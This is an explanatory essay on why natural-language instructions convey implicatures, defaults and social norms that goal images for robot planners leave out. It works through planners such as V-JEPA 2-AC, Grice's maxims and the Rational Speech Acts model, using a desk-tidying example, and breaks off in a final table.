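# What natural-language instructions convey that goal images leave out: implicature, defaults and social norms

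## What a goal image and an instruction each give the agent

People usually tell a robot what result they want by giving it an instruction in words. Robotics researchers often use a goal image instead, which is a picture of the state the agent should bring about. Both describe an outcome, but a person who hears an instruction knows that the speaker chose the words for a reason, and so infers much that the speaker never said. Many systems that plan towards a goal image estimate how far the result of an action would be from the image and act to reduce the difference, without making such inferences.

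Suppose a desk holds a pile of receipts and a finished Lego car (the car comes from a robotics study on tidying). The owner either tells a robot "tidy up" or gives it a photograph of the desk as it should look, with the car at the back and the rest of the surface bare. Most people who heard the instruction would leave the car in one piece and put the receipts somewhere safe, though the owner mentioned neither. The photograph shows that the car should stay in one piece, but it shows only that the receipts are no longer on the desk.

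The literal content of an instruction or image is what it strictly requires, before any inference about its sender. "Tidy up" requires only that the desk end up in better order, while the photograph specifies even the angle of the car. Pragmatic inference is working out what the sender meant from what they sent, the context, and what they could have sent instead.

### How a distance planner works

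A distance planner is an agent that picks the actions whose predicted result lies closest to the encoded goal image. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta built a well-documented example, V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

The system first converts the current camera frame and the goal image into numbers. It uses an encoder, a neural network that Assran and colleagues trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder turns each image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers for each patch, or about 360,000 numbers per image. The planner then works only with these numbers.

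Next it needs to know what its actions would lead to. For this it has a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Assran and colleagues trained this second network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. Given the encoding of the current frame, the state of the arm and a candidate sequence of movements, the network outputs the encoding it expects the camera frame to have afterwards. The planner then scores the candidate:

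$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

- $a_{1:T}$ is the candidate, a sequence of $T$ actions. Each action is a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
- $z_k$ is the encoding of the current frame, and $s_k$ is the current state of the arm.
- $P$ is the world model. Its output is the predicted encoding $T$ steps ahead.
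- $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal image.
- The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance: subtract the two encodings number by number, ignore the minus signs, and add up the differences.
- $\mathcal{E}$, which Assran and colleagues call the energy, is the resulting score. Lower is better.

The planner searches for a low-energy action sequence using the cross-entropy method. It draws many random sequences, keeps those with the lowest energy, draws new ones near them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. In one timed comparison, the planner drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds per action, while looking only one step ahead.

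Using real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. These tasks required three goal images: one of the object in the gripper, one of the object near its destination, and one of the finished state. The planner switched from one image to the next on a fixed schedule.

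Its successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), drops the intermediate pictures and specifies the goal with a single image of the final state and no text. It keeps the same distance objective but enlarges the world model to 8 billion parameters. The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. For context, Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. π0.5 succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials and 0% of lifting trials. They warn that the two kinds of system are not directly comparable, because they differ in training as well as in how they receive the goal. Still, an instruction helps only if the robot has learned what its words mean, and π0.5 may have failed at lifting because verbs such as "lift" are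 rare in its training data.

Assran and colleagues count the reliance on pictures among the limits of their system. For robots outside the laboratory, they write, "it may be more natural to express goals in other forms", and they name language. The practical difficulty is that a person often has to complete the task first to produce a goal image. Cui, Niekum and colleagues had already observed in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) that this defeats the purpose of having the robot. Zholus and colleagues made their goal images this way, by running the arm through a preset motion and placing the object by hand. The owner of the desk would likewise have to tidy it herself before she could give the robot a goal image, unless she had an old photograph of it tidy.

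A sentence is easy to produce, but a distance planner cannot use it directly. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a purely visual encoding offers no direct way to compare a predicted future with a sentence. Several systems from 2026 let a world model plan towards an instruction without a photograph of the goal, including the one in that paper and those in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) and *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). These systems may or may not pick up what a speaker implies, because a system can accept a sentence and still act only on its literal content.

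### One target point, many acceptable states

The formula describes success only through the encoding $z_g$, and every departure from it adds to the score. A close relative of V-JEPA 2-AC that uses squared differences computes a single cost from the encodings of all 256 patches (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*). On the desk, the patches that show the lamp's shadow count by the same rule as the patches that show the car. Encoders do discard some detail. Assran and colleagues chose a training method that favours the predictable parts of a scene over details such as the exact position of each blade of grass. But nothing in the training connects how predictable a detail is in video with whether it matters to the desk's owner.

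The owner's goal is better described as a set of acceptable states. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard task in which robots and simulated agents bring a physical environment into a specified goal state. It defines the goal state as any member of a set of acceptable states, $S^*$. One convenient way to describe this set is to list conditions that all its members satisfy. Tolerances differ between objects. For example, a book may go anywhere on a table, while a flower has to go into a narrow vase.

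For the desk, $S^*$ contains every state in which the car is whole and the receipts are somewhere the owner can find them. Distance to a photograph is a poor measure of whether a state belongs to this set. The car may be fine on either side of the desk, but the robot would do some needless work to match its position in the photograph. The robot could also shred the receipts and still match the photograph, because a desk with the receipts in a drawer can look exactly the same. Measuring the distance more accurately would not prevent this loss.

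The distance can mislead even when everyone agrees on the goal. In one simulated task used in recent work by Mylonas and Spyropoulos, a ball has to pass through a doorway into another room. A position just across the wall from the goal looks close to it, so the planner tends to stay there, and it succeeded from the wrong room in only 6 of 25 cases. After they trained a small extra network on the planner's own attempts, it succeeded in 24 of 25.

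Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, examined the gap between distance and success more directly. In their simulated stacking task, a trial succeeds if the robot's hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm. When they decoded the hand's position from the model's encoding, the typical error was 3.2 cm, more than the 2 cm allowed. They then trained the model to retain the positions of both hand and cube, which raised the success rate from 30.1% to about 35%. The gain is modest and comes from one training run per model.

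Both repairs make a planner better at reaching the state in the picture, but they don't settle who decides which states are acceptable. In Hara and Suzuki's experiments, that decision came from the benchmarks and from the researchers, who wrote down tolerances that a photograph does not include.

### What each medium leaves open

Batra and colleagues distinguish five ways to specify a goal. The examples on the right apply them to the desk.

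| Kind of goal | What the agent receives | For the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Target positions or movements of particular objects | Coordinates for the car |
| Image | A picture of the goal state | The photograph |
| Language | A description in words | "Tidy up" |
| Experience | Time in the environment while it is in the goal state | A look around on a day when the desk is tidy |
| Predicate | Conditions that must hold at the end | "The car is whole", "the receipts are in the drawer" |

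Predicates are the most exact of these goal specifications, though Batra and colleagues concede that people may not find them a natural way to communicate. An agent given an experience goal experiences the tidy state directly, but it may not know which features of that state matter. Batra and colleagues suggest also letting it explore environments that are not in the goal state, so it can learn the difference.

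Images and sentences can both be underspecified, meaning that they leave open which of several outcomes is wanted. In images, this is usually because something is outside the frame or hidden, for example in a cupboard. Batra and colleagues note that if an object does not appear in the goal image, any placement out of view satisfies the image, and that it is hard to show in a picture that one object should be inside another. The receipts are such a case, and so are the contents of a closed drawer. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses the drawer example to explain why a world model should be able to predict several possible futures instead of one. Its planner explores the places about which its predictions disagree, and this raised success on partly hidden tasks by up to 22%. Such exploration helps a robot find a fridge that it cannot see yet. It doesn't help if the goal image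 itself shows a closed drawer, because the robot can open the drawer and still not know what the owner wants in it.

More pictures would help. Batra and colleagues mention video and carefully chosen camera positions, and the owner could photograph the open drawer with the receipts inside, but she would first have to realise that the robot might otherwise get this wrong.

Unlike a goal image, the instruction "move the chair to the right of the sofa" fits many positions of the chair. *RT-Sketch* (2024) gives the example of a household robot setting a table, where an instruction to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table does not settle where each of them goes. The paper criticizes goal images for the opposite problem, that they fix a great deal of detail nobody cares about. Language can be underspecified because it is ambiguous or because it is vague. An expression is ambiguous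 if it has several distinct readings, as when "that one" could refer to either of two boxes. An expression is vague if it has no sharp boundary. "Tidy" is vague because no particular number of stray papers makes a desk untidy.

Goal images and instructions both leave things out, but speakers often expect the listener to fill in what they omit. *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark for robots that assist people, starts from the example of a woman who is bottling fruit and needs a knife. She may not spell out her request, partly because she assumes the robot knows what she is trying to do. The benchmark therefore has the robot watch a simulated person at work before it receives an instruction that may be ambiguous, so that the person's earlier actions provide evidence of what the instruction means. The distance planner has no comparable step, and its formula includes nothing about the person who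 supplied the goal image.

### What a listener adds

A listener told to "tidy up" supplies several kinds of unstated information. An implicature is something the speaker conveys without saying, so the listener has to infer it. A default is an assumption that holds unless the speaker or the situation cancels it, such as that the owner still wants her receipts. A social norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, such as not throwing away other people's belongings.

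Batra and colleagues argue that an agent should get no credit for moving the right objects if it wrecks the rest of the scene, so they add a "do no harm" test that the agent must pass to score at all. The task's designer decides how to write the test, which in its simplest form checks that objects outside the task have not moved. That check works when the task names its objects. "Tidy up" names none, so everything on the desk might be part of the task, and a rule against moving other things would protect either the whole desk or nothing on it. A home also has no task designer, so the owner has to state what the robot should leave alone, an engineer has to build those limits in, or the robot has to infer them.

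A goal image protects the things it shows. A robot that took the Lego car apart would end up far from the goal image, whereas "tidy up", taken literally, would allow it to put the bricks back in their box. This protection covers only what is in the frame, and only in the final state. V-JEPA 2-AC scores where a sequence of actions ends, so a cup of coffee that tips over behind the desk along the way adds nothing to the energy unless the camera can see the result.

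A photograph usually has more literal content than an instruction, so the case for language has to rest on what the agent can infer from it. Those inferences can go wrong. A robot that infers too little from "tidy up" may throw the receipts away, and one that infers too much may start tidying the drawers too. What does inference from language add to the literal content of a request, and does the vagueness of language cancel the gain?

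## How a listener infers more than was said

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." He understands that she isn't going, though her words mean only that she has to work. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study such cases systematically and introduced the term "implicature" for what Barb conveys here. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, which explains that Alan can infer her answer because he assumes she is responding to his question and knows that going to a party is not work.

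Grice defined implicature for statements, but the encyclopedia treats orders such as "tidy up" as similar in the relevant respects. The reasoning therefore carries over if we count an instruction as "true of" any outcome that would comply with it, much as a statement is true or false of a situation.

### Grice's maxims and the steps of an inference

Grice's Cooperative Principle is that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. He spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

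- Quality: say what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice thought these rules applied to cooperation in general, not only to speech. Someone helping a friend build a house hands over a hammer when the friend needs one, not a tennis racket, and chooses straight nails rather than bent ones. Listeners expect the same good sense from speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) retells his example of a driver who says that he is low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the speaker thinks the station is open, because nobody would bother to mention a closed one.

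Grice also gave a general pattern for working out an implicature. For the desk with the receipts and the Lego car, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The owner has said only "tidy up".
2. The listener has no reason to think she is being uncooperative, so he takes her to have given him the information he needs.
3. If she wanted the receipts destroyed, she would have given him too little information, because he would hardly do that without clearer words. To make sense of her as cooperative, he has to suppose that she wants them kept.
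4. She knows that he can see this.
5. She has done nothing to stop him from thinking it, so she intends him to think it, or is at least willing to let him.

The last step lets the owner cancel the inference. If she says "tidy up, and bin the lot", she does not contradict herself, and the listener stops assuming that she wants the receipts. Whether an inference can be cancelled in this way is a standard test for telling an implicature from literal content. "Put the receipts in the drawer, and bin the lot" fails the test because the orders conflict. The situation can also cancel an implicature, for instance if the owner is holding a rubbish bag open over the desk and has just remarked that the receipts are duplicates.

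An engineer could protect the receipts with a fixed rule against discarding paper, but the rule would still apply after the owner said to throw everything away. A listener who had only inferred that she wanted to keep them would change his mind when she said this.

### Why the maxims predict too much

The standard objection is that the same steps also lead to implicatures nobody intends. Someone who says "some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do. The textbook explanation is that "all athletes smoke" would have been more informative, so a cooperative speaker who didn't say it must think it is false. But "several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also more informative, and the speaker does not imply that those are false. The philosopher Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew Stone call this the symmetry problem.

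The desk example has the same problem. The owner could have said "file the receipts and leave the car" but didn't, so by the reasoning of step 3 she does not want that. This has the same form as the argument for saving the receipts, but it leads to the opposite conclusion.

The maxim of Quantity alone does not determine which conclusion a listener should draw. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller asks another where a friend lives, and the other replies "somewhere in the South of France". Grice inferred that the second traveller does not know the town, whereas the textbook's treatment of "some athletes" would infer that a more exact answer is false.

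One reply limits which alternatives count. The linguist Laurence Horn observed that words such as "all", "most", "many" and "some" form a scale, and that a speaker who uses a weaker one usually implies that the stronger ones do not apply. Words on such scales tend to be common single words, which excludes "13% of all" but not "several". The reply also helps less with instructions, because people don't choose them from a short scale. "Throw everything away" is longer than "tidy up", yet the inference about the receipts depends on treating it as an alternative.

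The philosopher Patrick Rysiew proposed weakening step 3 so that the listener needs to find only what the speaker probably wants, as the best explanation of her words. Wayne Davis objects that a speaker can imply something even when the evidence does not make it the most likely reading. Davis thinks people learn most implicatures as customs along with their language, and work out the rest as they work out anyone's intentions, using cooperation as one clue among several. On that view, a listener could learn from examples what people usually mean by "tidy up", without deriving it from maxims.

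Davis's objection is fair about what a speaker meant, since she may mean something that nobody could have guessed. But a robot has to act on the evidence it has, which can support at most a probable reading.

### Neo-Gricean and relevance theories

Neo-Griceans keep Grice's approach but use fewer principles. Horn reduced most of the maxims to two, "Say as much as you can" (the Q principle) and "Say no more than you must" (the R principle). If someone says "he entered a house", listeners apply Q and conclude that it was not his own house, since otherwise the speaker would have said "his house". If someone says "he broke a finger", they apply R and assume the usual case, that he broke his own.

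For "tidy up", both principles favour keeping the receipts. R implies that the owner means tidying in the usual way, and Q implies that she would have said so if she wanted everything thrown out. In general, though, a listener needs to know which principle to apply, and neither explains why the finger and house examples are interpreted differently. Stephen Levinson gives Q priority, while Yan Huang gives it to R. Davis points out that Levinson's ordering makes the finger example hard to explain and Huang's makes the house example hard to explain.

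Levinson also kept a version of Manner, which says that speakers use unusual wording for unusual situations. "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she did not just press the button. An owner who asked a helper to "get the desk to look empty" would likewise suggest that they wanted something other than ordinary tidying.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson departed further from Grice. In their relevance theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it improves the listener's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose a doctor can tell a patient "you are ill", "you have the flu", or "you have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843". The second is the most relevant because it is more informative than the first and easier to process than the third. Listeners presume that an utterance is worth processing and is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and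 preferences. They try interpretations in order of effort and stop at the first that meets this expectation. A person who hears "tidy up" would settle on ordinary tidying without needing to consider what else the owner could have said.

Critics reply that nobody can measure mental effort or improvements in knowledge, so the theory can explain an interpretation afterwards but cannot predict it. The clause about the speaker's preferences makes prediction even harder, since Barb might have preferred to dodge Alan's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Grice treats the two theories as compatible. Grice showed how a speaker and listener could reason using everyday ideas about belief and purpose, whereas Sperber and Wilson proposed an empirical hypothesis about mental processing.

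### The Rational Speech Acts model

Attempts to implement Grice's maxims directly in a program have had to contend with how loosely he stated them and how much they overlap (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022, *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*). The Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives similar behaviour from the single assumption that speakers choose words that are informative and take little effort to say.

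The model has three layers, each a formula. The formulas here follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), with simpler symbols. The sign $\propto$ means that the values on the right must still be scaled to add up to 1.

The literal listener, $L_0$, considers only what the words strictly mean:

$$L_0(o \mid m) \propto p_0(o)\cdot [\![m]\!](o)$$

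The speaker, $S_1$, chooses among the available messages by predicting how the literal listener would take each one:

$$S_1(m \mid o) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid m) - c(m)]\big)$$

The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, reasons backwards from the speaker's choice to what she wanted:

$$L_1(o \mid m) \propto p_1(o)\cdot S_1(m \mid o)$$

- $o$ is an outcome the owner might want, and $m$ is a message.
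- $L_0(o \mid m)$ and $L_1(o \mid m)$ are the probabilities that the two listeners give to $o$ after hearing $m$. $S_1(m \mid o)$ is the probability that a speaker who wants $o$ chooses $m$.
- $[\![m]\!](o)$ is 1 if $m$ is true of $o$ and 0 otherwise.
- $p_0(o)$ and $p_1(o)$ are the priors, meaning how likely each listener thinks each outcome is before hearing anything. Scontras and colleagues normally give the literal listener equal priors.
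- $c(m)$ is the cost of the message, such as the effort of saying it.
- $\alpha$ is the speaker's rationality. The higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best message.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula combines three of Grice's maxims. She never uses a message that is false of the outcome she wants (Quality), she prefers messages true of fewer outcomes (Quantity), and she avoids messages that take more effort to produce (Manner).

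### The desk in numbers

Suppose the owner might want one of three outcomes:

- T: the receipts filed and the car left where it is.
- C: everything moved off the desk, with nothing discarded.
- D: everything discarded.

The speaker can choose from three messages. "Tidy up" is literally true of all three outcomes, "clear the desk" of C and D, and "throw everything away" of D only. With a rationality parameter of 1 and no penalty on any message, she chooses each message in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on hearing it, would give to the outcome she wants.

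If she wants D, the literal listener would give it a probability of 1/3 after "tidy up", 1/2 after "clear the desk" and 1 after "throw everything away". These add up to 11/6, so she says "tidy up" with probability (1/3) ÷ (11/6) = 2/11, or 0.18. If she wants C, two messages fit, and she says "tidy up" with probability 0.40. If she wants T, only "tidy up" fits, so she always says it.

| | T | C | D |
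|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener after "tidy up" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Literal listener after "clear the desk" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Literal listener after "throw everything away" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this outcome says "tidy up" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pragmatic listener after "tidy up", equal priors | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Pragmatic listener after "tidy up", priors 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

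Dividing the three values in the fourth row by their sum, 1.58, gives the fifth row. A listener with no idea what people usually want from a tidy desk still favours T, because an owner who wanted one of the other outcomes would probably have said something else. The last row is for a listener who already thinks that few people want their receipts thrown away. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank give the literal listener the same priors as the pragmatic one, which changes the last row to 0.92, 0.08 and less than 0.01.

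If the owner says "tidy up, and bin the lot", the message is true only of D, so the probability of T drops to zero whatever the priors. The model also covers the case where the situation cancels the inference. If the office is closing down, for example, the listener might begin with 0.05 for T, 0.25 for C and 0.70 for D. After hearing "tidy up", he still considers D the most likely, but its probability falls from 0.70 to 0.46 because an owner who wanted everything discarded could have said so more plainly.

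### What the alternatives add and what the prior adds

The 0.87 in the table combines the priors with evidence from the owner's choice of words, and odds show how much each contributes. An owner who wants T is 5.5 times as likely to say "tidy up" as one who wants D (1 against 2/11), and the priors in the last row of the table make T 14 times as likely as D. Multiplying the two gives odds of 77 to 1 for T over D. For T over C, the choice of words contributes a factor of 2.5 and the priors 2.8, which gives 7 to 1. With these numbers, the priors do more than the wording to protect the receipts.

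Scontras and colleagues measure the pragmatic part by taking the pragmatic listener's probability for an outcome and subtracting the probability he would have reached from the same priors and the literal meaning alone. "Tidy up" is literally true of all three outcomes, so the number to subtract here is the prior.

With equal priors, the result is +0.30 for T, −0.08 for C and −0.22 for D. With the unequal priors, it is +0.17, −0.13 and −0.04. The better the listener knows what owners tend to want, the less he gains from thinking about alternatives. Most of what he still gains is evidence against clearing the desk rather than against throwing things away.

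Reasoning about the speaker and relying on background knowledge are easy to confuse in an experiment. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) discusses people who hear that a film has started and conclude that it has not finished. They may conclude this because they know that films do not start and finish at the same moment, rather than through implicature. Similarly, a robot told to "tidy up" a desk may file the receipts because of what it knows about receipts. To find out whether it reasons about the speaker, an experimenter would have to keep the desk the same and vary what the owner could have said.

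The prior reflects defaults and social norms, and an agent that had learned them could apply them to any request, including a goal image. The factors of 5.5 and 2.5, however, depend on someone having chosen one message over others.

In simple games, people weigh both sources much as the model predicts. In one that Goodman and Frank describe, a speaker must identify a friend among three faces: one with glasses, one with glasses and a hat, and one with neither. She can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". On hearing "glasses", most people choose the face without a hat, because the speaker could have said "hat" to pick out the other one. In another set of experiments, participants bet $100, divided between possible answers about geometric shapes. Their average bets closely matched the model's predictions once the researchers had measured their priors separately.

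The basic model fits less well when the listener's prior is very strong. Scontras and colleagues report an experiment by Judith Degen and others in which participants read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that an observer said "some of the marbles sank". Almost everyone expects marbles to sink, so under the basic model a listener would still think it likely that all of them sank. Participants instead inferred that some had floated. Degen and her co-authors explain this by allowing the listener to question his own prior. Hearing such an odd remark, he may suspect that these are not ordinary marbles. Likewise, if an owner says "throw everything away" about a desk with a prized model on it, the listener might wonder whether he has misjudged the model's value.

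The speaker might also be exaggerating, which the basic model cannot represent because its speaker never uses a message that is literally false of what she wants. Later versions let the speaker convey only part of the situation, such as how she feels about it. A listener can then take "I paid a million dollars for this coffee" to mean that it was annoyingly expensive. Without that extension, a listener would take an exasperated "just burn it all" as a literal request.

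### Who supplies the alternatives

The desk calculation began with three messages given in the example. Fried and colleagues call it a key limitation of RSA that the speaker chooses from a known and fixed set of messages. A researcher can provide that set in an experiment, but a listener in a home has to guess what the owner considered saying, and small changes to that guess can alter the conclusion.

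| Change to the desk model | Equal priors: T, C, D | Priors 0.70, 0.25, 0.05: T, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.63, 0.25, 0.11 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.01 |
| Add "file the receipts and leave the car", true only of T | 0.30, 0.48, 0.22 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.03 |
| Add the same message at a cost of 2 | 0.55, 0.31, 0.14 | 0.82, 0.16, 0.01 |
| Remove "throw everything away" | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 |
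| Speaker picks at random among true messages | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.02 |
| Speaker's rationality is 4 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.06, under 0.01 |
| Speaker says "tidy up" whatever she wants | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |

The second row shows the symmetry problem numerically. The owner could have asked for T by name, so the listener takes her not doing so as evidence against T and, with equal priors, thinks she wants the desk cleared. An RSA modeller can address this by giving the added message a higher cost because it is longer. At a cost of 2, an owner who wants T would usually not use that message, and the listener again favours T. But nothing in the model fixes the cost at 2. Horn's scales have the same gap, but in RSA a modeller can fill it with a number and test that number against what people do.

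Scontras and colleagues describe a variant that replaces cost with salience, meaning how easily a message comes to mind. Some evidence for this comes from children. Most five-year-olds in one study accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had jumped. Yet three-year-olds show signs of making the right inference in games like the one with the faces, where they can see the alternatives. Goodman and Frank find this consistent with the idea that young children can do the reasoning but do not yet think of "all" when they hear "some".

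The listener may also be unsure which messages the speaker had in mind. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* describes a model in which he considers several possible sets of messages and weights each by how likely it is. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner considered "file the receipts and leave the car" (at no cost), T is 0.52 with equal priors.

A language model can propose the alternatives instead. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale, such as "early winter" for 75 between hot and cold. A language model played the literal listener and generated other clues the speaker might have given. Adjusting its guesses with the three RSA formulas did not make them significantly more accurate, though the same method clearly improved the clues when the model played the speaker.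 One possible reason is that the model's first guesses were overconfident. Another is that a system trained on human conversation already interprets clues pragmatically, leaving the formulas little to add. Generating the alternatives removes the need to write them by hand, but it does not guarantee that the speaker thought of them.

The basic model cannot derive some implicatures even when it is given the right alternatives. "Stopped the machine" and "got the machine to stop" have the same literal meaning, so the model's listener draws the same conclusion from both, no matter how much longer one is. In *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015) consider phrases like "some or all" a deeper problem, because the basic model's structure rules out the right reading. Their solution is to model the speaker and listener as uncertain about the literal meanings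 of the words.

### Careless, uninformed and uncooperative speakers

The model's listener assumes that the speaker chose her words with some care, but real speakers are often in a hurry. Goodman and Frank call the assumption "perhaps optimistic" and cite a large body of evidence that speakers make errors and neglect the listener's point of view.

How much this matters depends on the kind of carelessness. An owner who picks at random among the messages that are true of what she wants still gives the listener some evidence, because three messages are true for someone who wants D and only one for someone who wants T. An owner who says "tidy up" out of habit, whatever she wants, gives no evidence, so the listener has only his prior, as the last row of the table shows. A robot that has worked for her before could notice this habit and give less weight to her exact words.

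Careful speakers often say more than they need to in case the listener misses an inference. In the game with the faces, people who can choose their own words tend to say "glasses and no hat", although "glasses" should be enough. The owner does the same when she adds "but keep the receipts". Adding this takes little effort, but she has to foresee the mistake.

The speaker may also lack information. Scontras and colleagues give the example of someone who sees an empty plate with pizza crumbs on a desk and reports that John ate some of the pizza. A listener who knows that she never saw the box should not conclude that John left any. In experiments by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller, people drew the "not all" inference less often when they knew that the speaker had only partial information. Similarly, if the owner of the desk thinks the pile is junk mail, her not saying "throw everything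 away" shows little about what she would want done with receipts.

Politeness can also weaken the inference. A host who wants a guest's papers gone may say "tidy up" because "throw everything away" would sound rude. If the listener knows that she would never use the harsher phrase, her avoiding it is no longer evidence against D. The probability of D then rises from 0.11 to 0.22 with equal priors, but only from 0.01 to 0.02 with the unequal priors, so a listener who knows what people usually want is much less exposed to this mistake.

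The inference can mislead when the speaker is uncooperative. Suppose a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implies that he was not at the bank, perhaps to hide that he was. A listener who applies Grice's steps will believe him. Those steps assume that speaker and listener share a goal and that both know it, and neither is true in a courtroom. RSA can represent speakers with other aims, but the listener then has to infer those aims as well as the message.

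An owner who wants her desk tidied has little reason to deceive her own robot, so habit and missing information are more likely to cause problems. Deception becomes more likely when other people can give the robot orders. A flatmate with a grudge could tell it to "tidy up" a desk that isn't his, and the robot could infer exactly what he meant without learning whether he had any right to ask.

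## Defaults and social norms that an instruction brings with it

In the desk calculation, the owner's receipts stayed out of the bin more because of what the listener already believed about owners, desks and receipts than because of her wording. Much of the case for instructions over goal images depends on the assumption that words prompt the listener to apply such beliefs. Particular words do prompt some of them, but the listener would apply others even if the owner had said nothing.

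### Presumptive meanings

The linguist Stephen Levinson argued in *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) that many implicatures are defaults. He added a third level of meaning between what a sentence literally means and what a particular speaker means by it. This level is what people normally convey when they use an expression of that type. A listener presumes this normal meaning without having to work out the particular speaker's intentions, and gives it up if the context conflicts with it.

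Levinson argued that people infer much faster than they can speak, so speakers save time by leaving out whatever the listener can fill in by rule. Two of his rules correspond to Horn's Q and R principles. The first is that what a speaker doesn't say isn't so. If the owner says "throw out some of the receipts", the listener therefore keeps the rest. The second is that a plain description refers to the normal case. If she says "put the receipts in the drawer", he uses the drawer of that desk and puts them in whole, though torn receipts in a neighbour's drawer would also fit her words.

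Other researchers doubt that listeners make these inferences automatically. In a 2004 experiment by Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck, people who rejected "some elephants are mammals", on the grounds that all elephants are, took longer to answer than people who accepted it. This suggests that inferring "not all" from "some" takes extra work. The dispute matters for robots because an engineer could list defaults that attach to expressions, but a robot would have to work out context-dependent inferences each time.

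Levinson's rule about plain descriptions also covers "tidy up". The listener should take it to mean ordinary tidying, but still has to know what that involves.

### Searle's background

The philosopher John Searle thought that even the literal meaning of a sentence is definite only against a background of practices and facts that people take for granted. In *The Background of Meaning* (1980), he compared the orders "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". Someone who runs over the cake with a lawnmower has not obeyed, although "cut" has the same literal meaning in both orders. In *Literal Meaning* (1978), he imagined a customer who orders a hamburger and gets one encased in a block of solid plastic. The customer never said that he wanted to be able to eat it.

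Adding words to an instruction doesn't remove the need for background assumptions, because the new words depend on them too. A robot told to "put the receipts where I can find them" could comply by gluing them to the ceiling. The owner could rule that out, but there would always be other odd ways to comply.

If Searle is right, the desk calculation made the literal content of "tidy up" too broad by counting throwing everything away as a way to comply. Searle could answer that a robot that did this would not have tidied, just as the person with the lawnmower has not cut the cake. The literal content would then rule out throwing away the receipts before the listener reasoned about the owner. A follower of Grice can keep the broader literal content and count the rest as inference. On both accounts, the listener has to know what people do when they tidy, which he can't learn from a dictionary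 or from Grice's maxims.

### Leaving the rest alone

If the owner says "move the car to the back of the desk", most people would assume that the lamp, the keyboard and the books on the shelf should stay where they are. One reason is Levinson's first rule, by which she would have said so if she had wanted them moved.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty in describing actions in logic, the frame problem. A description of what an action changes doesn't by itself imply that everything else stays the same, for instance that moving the car leaves the colour of the lamp as it was. The frame problem is about working out what will stay the same, whereas the default about instructions concerns what should. A robot might correctly predict that its arm will knock over the lamp and still have no reason to avoid it.

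"Tidy up" names no objects, so to apply the default, the listener needs some idea of which things are already in order. In *RobotAgentBench*, a set of simulated household tasks for robots (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the tidying task comes with written notes on where the household keeps its belongings, and the robot should leave alone any object already in its proper place. In the task about receiving a guest, the robot should take the guest's usual snack and drink from the shelf and leave the other products there.

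### Three kinds of unstated assumption

The assumptions behind a request to tidy the desk differ in what they depend on and in what would cancel them.

| Kind | On the desk | Depends on | What would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based default | "Throw out some of the receipts" implies keeping the others | The wording | "In fact, throw them all out" |
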